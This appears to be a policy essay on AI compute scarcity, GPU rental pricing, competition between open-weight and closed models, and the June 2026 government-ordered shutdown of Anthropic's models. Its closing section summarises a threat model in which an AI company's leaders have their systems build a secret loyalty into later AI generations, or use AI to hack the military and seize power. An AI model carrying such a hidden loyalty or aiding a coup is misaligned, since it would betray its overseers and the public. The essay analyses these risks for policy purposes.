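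A fall of about 10% is the best supported of these figures, and it would leave the B200 at around twice its January price. 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026) gives several causes, including higher borrowing costs and a new US export order that left extra chips on the American market.

Elon Musk said that rents were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips where network speed matters little, and rising for large blocks with fast networks. His company SpaceX rents out chips, so he has an interest in high prices for large blocks. SpaceX was also offering a cluster of about 50,000 H200s at around $5 an hour each, well below Ornn's price of $6.53. If he is right, the cheaper chips would suit running a model better than training one, because training across 2,048 chips needs a fast network.

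### How scarcity works against a small developer

Suppose the 30 people who want to train an open model ask a neocloud for 2,048 chips for 33 days. The neocloud wants to earn as much as it can without going bankrupt, and it has nothing against the group or open models.

A neocloud has to buy chips before it can rent them out, and it borrows 70–80% of the cost. Lenders don't know how to judge demand for AI, so they look at who has agreed to rent the chips. CoreWeave paid 5.9% interest on a loan backed by a contract with Meta, while its unsecured bonds yield about 10%. In a model by Nishball and colleagues, a similar difference in interest cuts a neocloud's pre-tax margin from 14.8% to 5.4%. To restore the higher margin, the neocloud would have to charge a 30-person team about 11% more than it charges Meta for the same chips.

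Nvidia's guarantees substitute for the credit rating that neoclouds lack, and Nvidia takes part of their rental income in return. In one example, a neocloud rents out chips at $6.75 an hour, Nvidia guarantees $3.68, and Nvidia takes 40% of the difference, or $1.23. Nvidia also benefits from helping small customers because its largest ones are designing chips that compete with its own.

Shorter contracts usually cost more per hour. In July, a GB300 rented for about $6.75 an hour on a one-year contract and $4.00 on a six-year contract. Some of that gap reflects an expectation that rents will fall. If they do, the six-year customer will be overpaying by the end, and the neocloud that rents year by year will have to accept less. In April, though, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that long contracts were not always cheaper than on-demand rental, because some companies were paying extra to be sure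 of future chips. The 30 people can't sign for six years at any price, and even CoreWeave's three-year minimum would commit them to 33 times the hours they need.

The 30 people also need a cluster of an awkward size, 2,048 chips. A neocloud with 24,000 chips could rent them all to one frontier lab, or it could negotiate separately with a dozen customers of that size, any of whom might fail to pay. Leftover capacity comes in much smaller pieces. Thirty-two separate groups of 64 chips add up to 2,048, but they can't easily train one model together because the chips have to exchange results at every step.

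In the spring of 2026, customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Few old H100s came back on the market because frontier labs were renewing their contracts on them. Timing also hurts small teams, because they usually have to raise money before they can sign a contract, and by then the price may have changed. Ornn's Blackwell price rose from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour in two months early in 2026. A fixed budget in dollars, whether a team's own or a government grant, would have bought about a third fewer hours after the rise than before it.

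### Scarcity or market power?

All of this could result from a chip shortage in a competitive market, or from a few owners using their position to keep prices high or rivals weak. The difference matters because more chips would end a shortage, but market power could persist even if supply grew.

Idle chips would be one clue that a company is trying to starve competitors of computing power. A competitive seller loses money on every idle chip, but a company with market power might gain by holding some back. Exame cites a Cast AI finding that 95% of the GPU capacity in thousands of organisations was idle. Cast AI sells software for cutting cloud bills, so it has reason to look for waste. The idle chips were also held by customers, who had taken more than they needed for fear of losing access later. Microsoft discourages this by withdrawing chips from customers who leave them idle for a few hours.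 If a frontier lab renewed its old clusters and left them idle, that would look much more like an attempt to starve competitors, and usage records would show whether the clusters were idle. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that Anthropic is giving up about 50,000 H200s it rents from SpaceX, so it at least does not keep every chip it has.

Large chip owners often supply their competitors when the rent is high enough. Google rents chips to Anthropic, although its own researchers are short of them. Hindustan Times reports that Noam Shazeer, whom Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring back, left for OpenAI after Google cut his team's allocation in favour of another project. SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic and Google, both of which compete with its own model, Grok. Meta considered supplying Anthropic and decided against it for the time being, but it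 may have needed the chips itself. All these customers are very large companies, however, and nobody has shown whether a small open developer would get chips if it matched a favoured customer's price, deposit and guarantor.

Microsoft's priority list is harder to judge. If Microsoft ranks customers by their total cloud spending, a bank that buys a lot of storage may get chips ahead of a startup that would pay more for them. Microsoft may simply be rewarding good customers, or it may be using scarce chips to sell other services. Its records would show whether it turned down better offers for the chips and what it charges its own AI teams.

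Differences in the prices that small and large customers pay may not reflect the cost of serving them. SpaceX charged small customers $15 to $15.50 an hour for Blackwell chips until November, then cut the price to between $10 and $12, close to what Anthropic and Google pay. The cost of serving small customers can't have fallen by a fifth to a third within a week, so part of the old price was a premium SpaceX could charge because they had nowhere else to go. Any seller can charge such a premium while its competitors are sold out, and this one shrank as other chips became available, as one would expect if scarcity caused it.

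The hyperscalers' 71% does not settle the question either, because they compete with one another and with neoclouds. Each company's share of the well-networked clusters that a small developer could rent for a few months would be more useful, but nobody publishes it. 聯合新聞網's *周末鬼故事多一則？* cites TechCrunch's warning that the rental indices draw mostly on neoclouds, although hyperscalers dominate the market. Competition authorities could demand the missing contracts in an inquiry.

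If chips stay easier to find in 2027, small developers' contracts will be evidence of what caused the harsh terms of 2026, even without an inquiry. SpaceX already lets Anthropic and Google cancel on 90 days' notice after an initial period. If neoclouds again offer small customers one-year and monthly rentals, the cause was probably scarcity. If rents fall but the three-year minimums remain, the cause could be cautious lenders or market power. To tell which, an investigator would have to compare what lenders required of the neoclouds with what the neoclouds demanded of their customers.

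## The competition argument for supporting open developers

One argument for giving open developers public compute comes from competition policy. Its supporters say that open models keep AI cheap and let customers change supplier, and that the companies that control the chips have reasons to keep them from open developers. The argument has five premises:

1. Developers need a lot of compute to build and run competitive models, and nothing else can replace it.
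2. The companies that sell compute also own, fund or compete with model developers, so they may gain by keeping chips from their rivals.
3. Open models hold down prices and make it easier for customers to switch.
4. The market pays for too few open models, because most of the benefit goes to people who pay the developer nothing.
5. Public access to compute would lead to more open models, and so to more competition.

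Premises 2 and 4 are separate explanations for a shortage of open models. If cloud companies treat open developers fairly, premise 4 can still support the argument.

### How essential is compute?

Training takes chips, so the dispute over premise 1 is about how much a developer loses by having few of them. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes a cycle in which compute leads to better models, better models attract customers, and the customers' money buys more compute. If this is right, a developer that starts with few chips falls further behind each year.

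Chinese labs are a counterexample. American export controls limit the chips they can buy, yet in July 2026 the Beijing startup Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model only slightly less capable than the latest from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. The article says the chip shortage is partly why many Chinese labs design models that run efficiently.

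But Kimi K3 is also a large model, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot struggled to serve it. Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3* reports that the company stopped taking new subscribers within days, and quotes an observer who blamed a lack of GPUs. A developer with limited chips can evidently build a strong model but then be unable to meet demand. Premise 1 therefore seems right for anyone who trains large models from scratch. It is weaker for a company that adapts someone else's open model, because adapting one may take only a few dozen chips.

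### Suppliers with a stake in their customers' rivals

In January 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, ordered five companies to hand over documents about three partnerships. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), an FTC staff report, describes what the agency found. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Anthropic had received $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google. The investors received a share of the developers' profits or revenue, and in some cases exclusive rights or a say in decisions. The developers got discounted compute and promised to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud.

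The staff warned that a cloud company with such a stake might consider limiting other developers' access to compute. Economists call it foreclosure when a supplier withholds an input from a customer that competes with a business the supplier has an interest in.

Suppose a cloud company owns 25% of a closed lab. An open developer offers it $4 million for a month on a cluster that costs $3 million to run, so the rental would earn the cloud company $1 million. If the open developer trains and releases its model, the closed lab will have to cut its prices and will lose $10 million in profit. The cloud company's share of that loss is $2.5 million. If it refuses the rental, it gives up $1 million but avoids losing $2.5 million, so it ends up $1.5 million better off.

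Refusing to supply an open developer helps a cloud company only if the developer can't get chips elsewhere. If the developer has a 70% chance of finding another cluster, a refusal stops the release only 30% of the time and saves the cloud company $750,000 on average. That is less than the $1 million the company gives up by refusing, so it should take the customer. Competition between cloud companies can therefore protect an open developer even if some of those companies would like the developer to fail.

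A chip shortage lowers the cost of refusing an open developer. If another customer would pay $3.9 million for the same cluster, turning the developer away costs only $100,000. Refusing is then profitable unless the developer has a better than 96% chance of finding chips elsewhere. Foreclosure is also harder to detect in a shortage, because the cloud company can truthfully say that its cluster is full.

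But some people who download the model will rent chips from the same cloud company to run it. If chips are plentiful and these rentals would bring the company $2 million in profit, the release costs it only $500,000 overall. Giving up $1 million to prevent a $500,000 loss would be foolish.

The $10 million is the least certain number in the example. A model from a 30-person team would hardly hurt a frontier lab if a better one were already free to download. Cloud companies have a much stronger motive to foreclose an open developer near the frontier, but that developer probably has more suppliers to choose from.

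### What competition authorities have found

The FTC's documents show that small developers were short of chips, but they don't show that anyone was trying to foreclose them. One cloud company wrote in 2023 that it was "unable to serve a growing number of startups" that needed GPUs for short periods and couldn't sign long contracts. Another document contains a complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were using too much of the scarce supply, and it mentions hoarding. Its writer seems to have seen the concentration of chips as a problem for the cloud business, which suggests the company wasn't trying to cause it.

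The staff did not assess whether any company had broken the law, and they left the effect on competition for others to analyse. Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who became the FTC's chairman a few days later, voted to publish the report but objected to its warnings about the future. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions, and advised readers to skip the warnings or read them "with tremendous skepticism". He has a point about the evidence, because the staff showed that the investors had a motive for foreclosure but not that anyone acted on it.

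In a 2026 lawsuit, a Michigan pension fund accuses Microsoft of misleading shareholders about its cloud business, Azure. The fund alleges that Microsoft took chips away from profitable Azure customers to improve its Copilot assistant and do more AI research, according to ITPro's *Microsoft sued over performance of Azure business*. Microsoft told Reuters that the claims were "without merit", as The Standard's *Microsoft sued by shareholders over expenses, cloud business, AI* reports. Even if the fund is right, Microsoft may have expected Copilot to earn more in the long run. But Azure customers would still have had fewer chips, and some of them may have been Copilot's competitors.

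European authorities have concentrated on customers who find it hard to leave a cloud provider. In July 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority finished an investigation of cloud services, finding that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of customers' spending on basic cloud infrastructure, and that technical barriers and charges for moving data discouraged switching. The European Commission went further in June 2026, announcing its preliminary view that both companies' clouds should count as "gatekeepers", which would put them under stricter competition rules (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). A final decision may be weeks away, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*. Amazon replies that the European cloud market is already competitive.

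Most of these customers are businesses that keep their data and software in a cloud. An open developer that rents a cluster for a month, by contrast, can copy its weights to another company's machines when the month is over. The European findings are therefore better evidence of lock-in than of foreclosure.

One of the Commission's findings does bear on foreclosure. The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition* reports that, in the Commission's view, AI tools and partnerships have become a "decisive factor" when businesses choose a cloud. If so, when an open model catches up with the closed model of a cloud company's partner, the cloud company loses an advantage in attracting customers as well as value on its investment, because customers can get the open model on any cloud. Kim's (2026) *2 Microsoft Matters Could Help Shape AI Antitrust Outlook*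 reports that the FTC is also investigating whether Microsoft uses licensing terms and the AI features in its office software to lock in customers.

Companies that combine chips, clouds and models may also be more efficient. In one of the partnerships the FTC studied, a participant estimated that designing chips together had given better performance for the money. Large, predictable orders are cheaper to serve, so some of the discounts probably reflect lower costs. A rule that broke up these arrangements could make AI more expensive. But efficiency alone doesn't guarantee low prices. Companies pass on their savings when customers could otherwise go elsewhere, and under premise 3, open models give customers that option.

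### Do open models hold down prices?

A closed lab sets the price of its own model, but anyone with enough chips can sell access to an open model, so competing hosts push its price down towards the cost of running it. Hindustan Times gives the example of DeepSeek, which charged $0.28 per million tokens for its V4 Flash model in July 2026 while the cheapest other host charged $0.18. It also cites a comparison on a standard set of tests, in which DeepSeek's most capable model cost $0.04 per task, Kimi K3 $0.95 and Anthropic's Fable $2.75.

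Customers have noticed the difference. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among hundreds of models, customers used models from the top Chinese labs about as much as those from the top American ones in May 2026. In June, use of the American models rose by two-thirds while use of the Chinese ones tripled. In August, eight of OpenRouter's ten most-used models were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese, according to a report by Mozilla that Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* summarises. (Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, campaigns for open models.)

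OpenRouter's figures probably overstate the share of open models in the wider market, because the service attracts people who shop around. Companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic don't appear in the figures. Popular models also earn little when they are cheap. From May to September 2025, closed providers took 96% of the revenue from models on OpenRouter. If customers had used equal amounts of each, closed models would have cost 24 times as much per token as open ones on average.

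Download counts show a similar pattern but have problems of their own. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. Total downloads grew sixfold in a year, to 2.04 billion by March 2026. Chinese models accounted for 1.15 billion of these, American models for 723 million and European models for 163 million. The share of other developers' new adaptations that were based on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% by February 2026.

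Lambert and Brand point out that automated software inflates download counts, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to millions of people counts as a single download. About three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Those models are useful, but they put little pressure on the price of frontier models because few customers could use them as a replacement.

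Open models also make it easier to switch providers, because a company can take its adapted model to another host. A company that has adapted a closed model usually loses that work when it switches. Closed models can also disappear at short notice. In June 2026, the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market over security concerns, according to *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026). A customer with its own copy of an open model would not have lost it so suddenly.

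Cheaper open models don't hold down every price, though. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, says that organisations decide task by task whether to pay for closed models. When an open model is good enough for a task, a closed lab has to compete on price, but it can charge much more for work that only its model can do. How long it can do so depends on how far behind the open models are.

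### How far behind are open models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate of the gap between open-weight and closed models. For each open-weight model, Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and writer, found when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a capability index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

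This kind of gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lags at release also vary a lot, from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 to 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Ergo, so they are weak evidence that open models are steadily catching up.

Other methods give longer estimates of the gap. Epoch AI averages the gap since January 2026 on its own index. Mozilla uses the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs to do them. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with secret ones.

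| Estimate | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|
| Raschka, best model overall | 3 months |
| Raschka, best American model | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public questions | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, secret questions | 8–10 months |

The secret benchmarks are probably the fairer test, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz also suspects that Kimi K3 does better on benchmarks than in practical use, and guesses that it is about six months behind. He adds that "the months are denser now", meaning that when progress is fast, the same lag in months is a larger gap in ability. Labs may also have had equally good private models earlier, which would lengthen every estimate in the table.

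Still, all these estimates are short by the standards of other industries. A drug company can use a patent to keep generic copies off the market for years, while a frontier lab can charge what it likes for a new ability for perhaps three to ten months before a free model offers something similar. The lab then needs another new ability, and so far the leading labs have kept finding them. Interconnects describes a state of perpetual catch-up, in which many people keep paying for the best closed model while open models make older abilities cheap.

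The gap is wider for customers who want to run a model on their own machines. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists 64 or more chips for serving it. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model of any size scored three points below the overall leader, the best that fits on one server scored 10 points below, and the best that fits on a single GPU scored 23 points below. A hospital that needs to keep its data in the building may therefore get much less from open models than the three-point gap suggests.

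### Does the market fund too few?

A closed lab recovers its training costs by charging for every use of its model. An open developer can charge too, but its competitors can sell the same model without having paid to train it. The cheapest host of DeepSeek's model undercut DeepSeek by ten cents per million tokens. If that host's price just covers the cost of running the model, and DeepSeek's running costs are the same, DeepSeek has ten cents per million tokens to put towards training. To recover the $5.6 million cost of the final training run of its earlier model, V3, it would have to sell 56 trillion tokens to customers who could get the same thing for a third less.

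Users of an open model gain much more than its developer does. Someone who completes a million tasks with Kimi K3 instead of Fable saves $1.8 million at July's prices. If they run K3 on another company's servers, its developer, Moonshot, may earn nothing. Economists expect markets to produce too little of anything whose benefits go mostly to people who don't pay for it, which is why governments fund basic research.

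The best objection is that many strong open models already exist. Interconnects calls the competition among their developers brutal, and says that about four companies sell serious closed models, while far more release leading open ones. Chinese firms supply most of these open models, but Amazon, Nvidia, OpenAI and the American startup Thinking Machines have also released open-weight models. These companies all released their models without a Western government providing the chips.

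Many open developers have good business reasons to give models away. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, cloud companies rent out the servers, and a startup can use a free model to become known. Economists call this "commoditising the complement", which means making one product cheap so that people buy more of another. If enough companies do it, the spillovers don't matter much, because the companies recover the model's cost in other ways. Customers save the same amount whatever the developer's motive.

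But the supply of open models then depends on each company's strategy. Ravid Shwartz Ziv, an AI researcher at Meta, wrote in a post quoted by Big Technology that at companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft, the decision to release open models usually comes from a few researchers and "can change next week". Meta is an example. Its Llama models fell from 37.4% of the use of leading open models on OpenRouter in January 2025 to none a year later, according to Lambert and Brand. Most users seem to have coped well because DeepSeek and others had released better models by then, but they would have had a harder time if several large developers had stopped at once.

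Companies that give models away to sell chips also have little reason to publish their training data. Likewise, a cloud company can rent out just as many servers if it releases only the weights. Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases, and none included the data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. So premise 4 is most convincing for fully open models.

Some open models are also cheaper to make because their developers use distillation, which means training a model partly on a stronger model's outputs. Mowshowitz thinks that Moonshot distilled Kimi K3 to some extent, probably from Anthropic's Fable, though he thinks this is far from the whole explanation. Where developers rely on distillation, open models can't fully replace closed ones, because somebody has to build the stronger model first. If distilled models come out too quickly, the frontier lab may not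 earn enough to pay for its next model. A government that subsidises open developers for the sake of competition would have to decide how much investment in frontier models it is willing to lose. It could reduce the problem by funding original research and data instead of attempts to match recent closed models.

### The July 2026 letter

In July 2026, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which argues against restricting open models and emphasizes competition. It says open weights create rivalry among model developers, chip makers, cloud companies and application makers, and protect customers from being locked in to one provider.

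The letter's only request to policymakers on compute is "expanding access to compute for startups and researchers". It doesn't specify how much access, who should pay, or whether recipients should have to release their models. It also asks for investment in shared datasets and testing tools.

Twenty-five organisations signed the first version. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says that Microsoft organised the letter and that 235 companies eventually signed. Many of them would make money from wider use of open models:

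| Signatories | What they could gain |
|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD, Intel | More buyers for chips |
| Amazon, Google, Microsoft, CoreWeave, Nebius | More customers for rented chips |
| Together AI, Fireworks AI, Baseten | More models to host without paying to train them |
| Replit, Box, Perplexity | Cheaper models for their products, and more suppliers to choose from |
| Arcee AI, Mistral, Reflection | Easier access to chips, and freedom to release models |

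Forlini doubts that the signatories were mainly moved by principle. She writes that users of open models could become Nvidia's main customers as OpenAI and Anthropic turn to other chips. OpenAI signed too, although it mostly sells closed models. Forlini suggests it may worry about the government deciding which models companies can offer. Michele Catasta, the president of Replit, openly wanted lower prices and told her that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure".

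Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he also opposed a ban on open models but was more worried about chip exports, distillation and weak safety testing. He disputed the letter's claims about security. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since open models compete with the ones it sells.

These interests limit what a government can infer from the signatures, though they don't make the letter's argument wrong. Cloud companies lose nothing when taxpayers pay for a startup's chip time, and they may even receive the money. A rule requiring them to rent chips to competitors on fair terms would leave them worse off, but the letter doesn't propose one. So the signatures of Amazon, Google and Microsoft are weak evidence that these companies would never shut out a rival.

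### Would public compute increase competition?

David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker gave the best-known reason to doubt this argument in *Open (For Business)* (2023). They accept that open AI can offer transparency and let people reuse and extend models, but they argue that openness alone doesn't spread power more widely, because a few companies still control the compute, data and labour needed to build large models and run them for many users. Those companies can also benefit from openness. For example, Meta and Google released the programming tools PyTorch and TensorFlow for free. When outsiders build with these tools, their work fits easily into the two companies' systems.

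Marciniak also argues that several competing models may all depend on the same cloud provider or chip designer, so customers can have many models to choose from but very little choice of infrastructure. Most users of Kimi K3, for example, have to rent the chips to run it. Box's chief executive, Aaron Levie, wrote after the model was announced that this was a "great time" to be an infrastructure provider.

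The critique is right about infrastructure, so premise 5 needs narrowing. If a government pays Microsoft or Amazon to host open developers, it may increase competition between models while strengthening the companies that are the concern in premise 2. Competition between models is still valuable on its own, because a customer who can run the same model on any of ten hosts is in a better position than one who depends on a single lab, even if all ten hosts buy from Nvidia. The government could also rent from smaller cloud companies or buy its own chips, which would do more to reduce dependence on the largest clouds, though not on Nvidia.

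A model that matches the best open models today will be out of date within months, and a grant of chip time doesn't give its developer any income to train the next one. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-term future of open models as more a question of economics than of ability. A government that pays for one training run will therefore probably be asked to pay for another the following year.

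How much another open model would add to competition depends on who can use the existing ones. For a buyer who is happy with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an American model that is three months further behind adds little pressure on prices. Other buyers can't or won't use Chinese models, and an American ban would have put every American company in that position. They would have to switch from a model 93 days behind the frontier to one 177 days behind, released by Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic. American alternatives do seem to be in demand. Lambert and Brand found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times the benchmark number of downloads for models of their size and time since release. A second or third strong American open model would protect these buyers against losing access to Chinese models or Amazon changing its mind about open releases.

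## The argument from concentrated control

Some people want more compute for open developers so that control over AI models is less concentrated, whatever happens to prices. Even if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind competed so hard that their best models cost almost nothing to use, those three companies would still decide what the models refuse to do, who may study them and whether they stay available.

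Marciniak calls this kind of control "private governance". A company's terms of service and technical choices can affect people much as public rules do, but the people affected have little chance to negotiate them. The danger is greatest when a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can get them reviewed. A provider can meet all four conditions whatever it charges, and a government can meet them too.

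The worries are that outsiders may be unable to check the models, that somebody may cut users off from them, and that a small group may use them to take political power.

### Can outsiders check the models?

The makers of a powerful model have reasons to play down its faults, so independent researchers should test it too. Proponents add that these researchers need more chips than they have and would do more testing if a government supplied the chips.

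Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, studied which institutions published more AI research, and which published less, after the field began to need special chips. In 2012 a program trained on GPUs unexpectedly won ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, and the method suddenly became popular. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences and used the conferences on other subjects, which the method had barely affected, to estimate how many AI papers each kind of institution would have published otherwise. Large technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than estimated, and universities ranked in the world's top 50 published 40 more. Universities ranked 201–300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301–500 published five fewer.

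The shift was large, but it is less clear that chips caused it. AI research also came to depend on scarce experts and private datasets, and Ahmed and Wahed infer the role of compute mainly from the words used in the papers. They say elite universities lacked compute, yet these universities gained almost as much as the firms did, partly by working with those firms.

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) takes a dataset of 650 notable models and examines the quarter that used the most training compute for their time. University labs made about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s, while industry-only teams made around 81% in 2022. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, and that Epoch AI found none from universities.

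But researchers can examine a model without having built it, provided its makers share enough. Besiroglu and colleagues checked 94 papers that presented new models at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. About 81% of all-university teams had published their code, compared with an estimated 49% of all-industry teams. When a company does share a model, outsiders use it. Google released its language model BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers studying it more than tripled between 2019 and 2021.

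The best-known evidence against the argument is a mid-2022 survey of AI researchers in the United States by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita et al., 2024) reports that 90% of respondents rated talent as very or extremely important to their most significant project, while 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budgets doubled, about half said they would hire people first, and only a fifth would buy compute first. Academics reported using about as many GPU-hours as industry researchers, though perhaps on slower chips.

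The survey is a weaker guide to work on today's largest models. It predates ChatGPT, and its respondents were already in the field and had mostly chosen projects they had enough compute for. One described "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". The people who used the most compute were the most worried about getting enough of it, especially the academics among them. So compute was not the main limit on AI research in general, but the scrutiny argument only requires that it limit the people who want to study large models.

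Foundation models are large general-purpose models that others adapt. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of papers about them at eight top conferences rose from 2% in 2022 to 35% in 2024. Academics led 4,851 of the foundation model papers and industry researchers led 1,425. The median paper used four GPUs, and researchers used Meta's open-weight Llama models most. So academics are still studying large models, but they rely heavily on ones that a company gave away.

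Having few chips doesn't stop researchers from being influential, either. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13,921 papers on language processing. Among papers from 2020 to 2023 that reported their GPUs, the best-equipped fifth had 84–90% of the computing capability each year but only 27–32% of the citations. Citations measure attention, though, and neither study covers the tests that nobody ran for lack of chips.

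Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Four H100s don't have enough memory to load Trinity Large, and Kimi K3 would need about 20 just to hold its weights. Researchers can pay a host to run such a model for them, but they usually need to run it themselves to study what happens inside it. A fairly small grant of chips would make a real difference to that research.

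Chips help much less with closed models, because the developer decides what outsiders see. More GPUs would not have restored the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report, for example. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore recommend independent audits and supervised access to companies' models alongside public compute.

Gelles and colleagues also warn that free compute might widen the gap among researchers, since heavy users would be the most eager to apply. Evidence from the United States suggests this worry is justified. Allen and Taufer found that the most research-intensive universities used roughly three-quarters of the computing time on shared national systems between 2014 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) doubts that wider access will do much to close the gap with large AI companies. But researchers can test models without matching the companies that train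 them, so public compute could improve scrutiny even if that gap stays wide.

### What happened in June 2026

People who build on a closed model depend on its developer and on any government that can give the developer orders. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was the company's first generally available model in the same class as Mythos, which it had earlier considered too dangerous for more than a handful of organisations.

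Three days later, the US government used export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered even its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

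The government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that it involved a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. InfoQ (2026) cites reports that Amazon's security team had flagged one to the White House. Anthropic said the technique had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could find them too.

On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI said it had told the government who was taking part, but Dawn reports that the government would approve every customer. OpenAI said this should not become "the long-term default", but according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), it cooperated because it thought cooperating was the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

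Access then returned in stages. A few American cybersecurity firms got Mythos 5 back in late June, DW reports, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for and deal with security risks. Fable 5 was available again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. OpenAI scheduled the general release of GPT-5.6 for 9 July (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*).

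### Would an open model have helped?

Haitham Mengad, co-founder of a music startup, told Dawn that losing Fable made him realise it was "almost like a drug". If his company had used an open model on its own chips, nobody could have switched it off, because neither a developer nor a government can recall a downloaded file.

A company using an open model on rented chips would also have escaped this order, which was addressed to a developer. But a government could order cloud companies to stop hosting a model. Five hyperscalers own 71% of the world's AI compute, and if they received such an order, the company would need a smaller or foreign host.

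Many users could not have switched easily. The best open models were months behind Fable and could not have replaced it at the tasks only it did well. A large open model is also expensive for one company to run by itself. Renting 64 H100s for Kimi K3 would cost about $126,000 a month, so a small company would have to share a host's chips with other customers. If millions of people had left Fable in the same week, those hosts would probably have run out of chips, as Moonshot did soon after announcing Kimi K3. The hosts could not have used the chips that had been running Fable, because Anthropic had them under contract.

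Dawn reports that the shutdown increased interest in open models, and that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. But the order came only in mid-June, so cheaper open models probably explain most of that fall.

A government that wants to protect users from a sudden shutdown therefore has to consider inference as well as training. Supporting open developers keeps recent weights available to download, but in an emergency users would also need spare chips to run them, and those chips would have to be outside the control of the government that ordered the shutdown. For example, a public computer in Texas would give a European hospital little protection from a shutdown ordered by the US government.

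There may also be fewer strong open models to fall back on in future. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if governments consider models like Mythos risky, China will not want them to be open either.

### Could a small group seize power?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make a much graver argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even dictators need soldiers to fight for them and officials to carry out their orders, and having to keep these people loyal limits what a ruler can do. If AI could do their work, a very small group might take over a country, even an established democracy.

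One person or a small group could use AI to seize power in several ways. A president might insist that military robots obey the president personally. The head of an AI company might have its systems build a secret loyalty into the next generation of AI, and later generations would pass it on until AI with that loyalty controlled weapons. Or a few people might keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup, spread propaganda or hack the army's machines. They would not have to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

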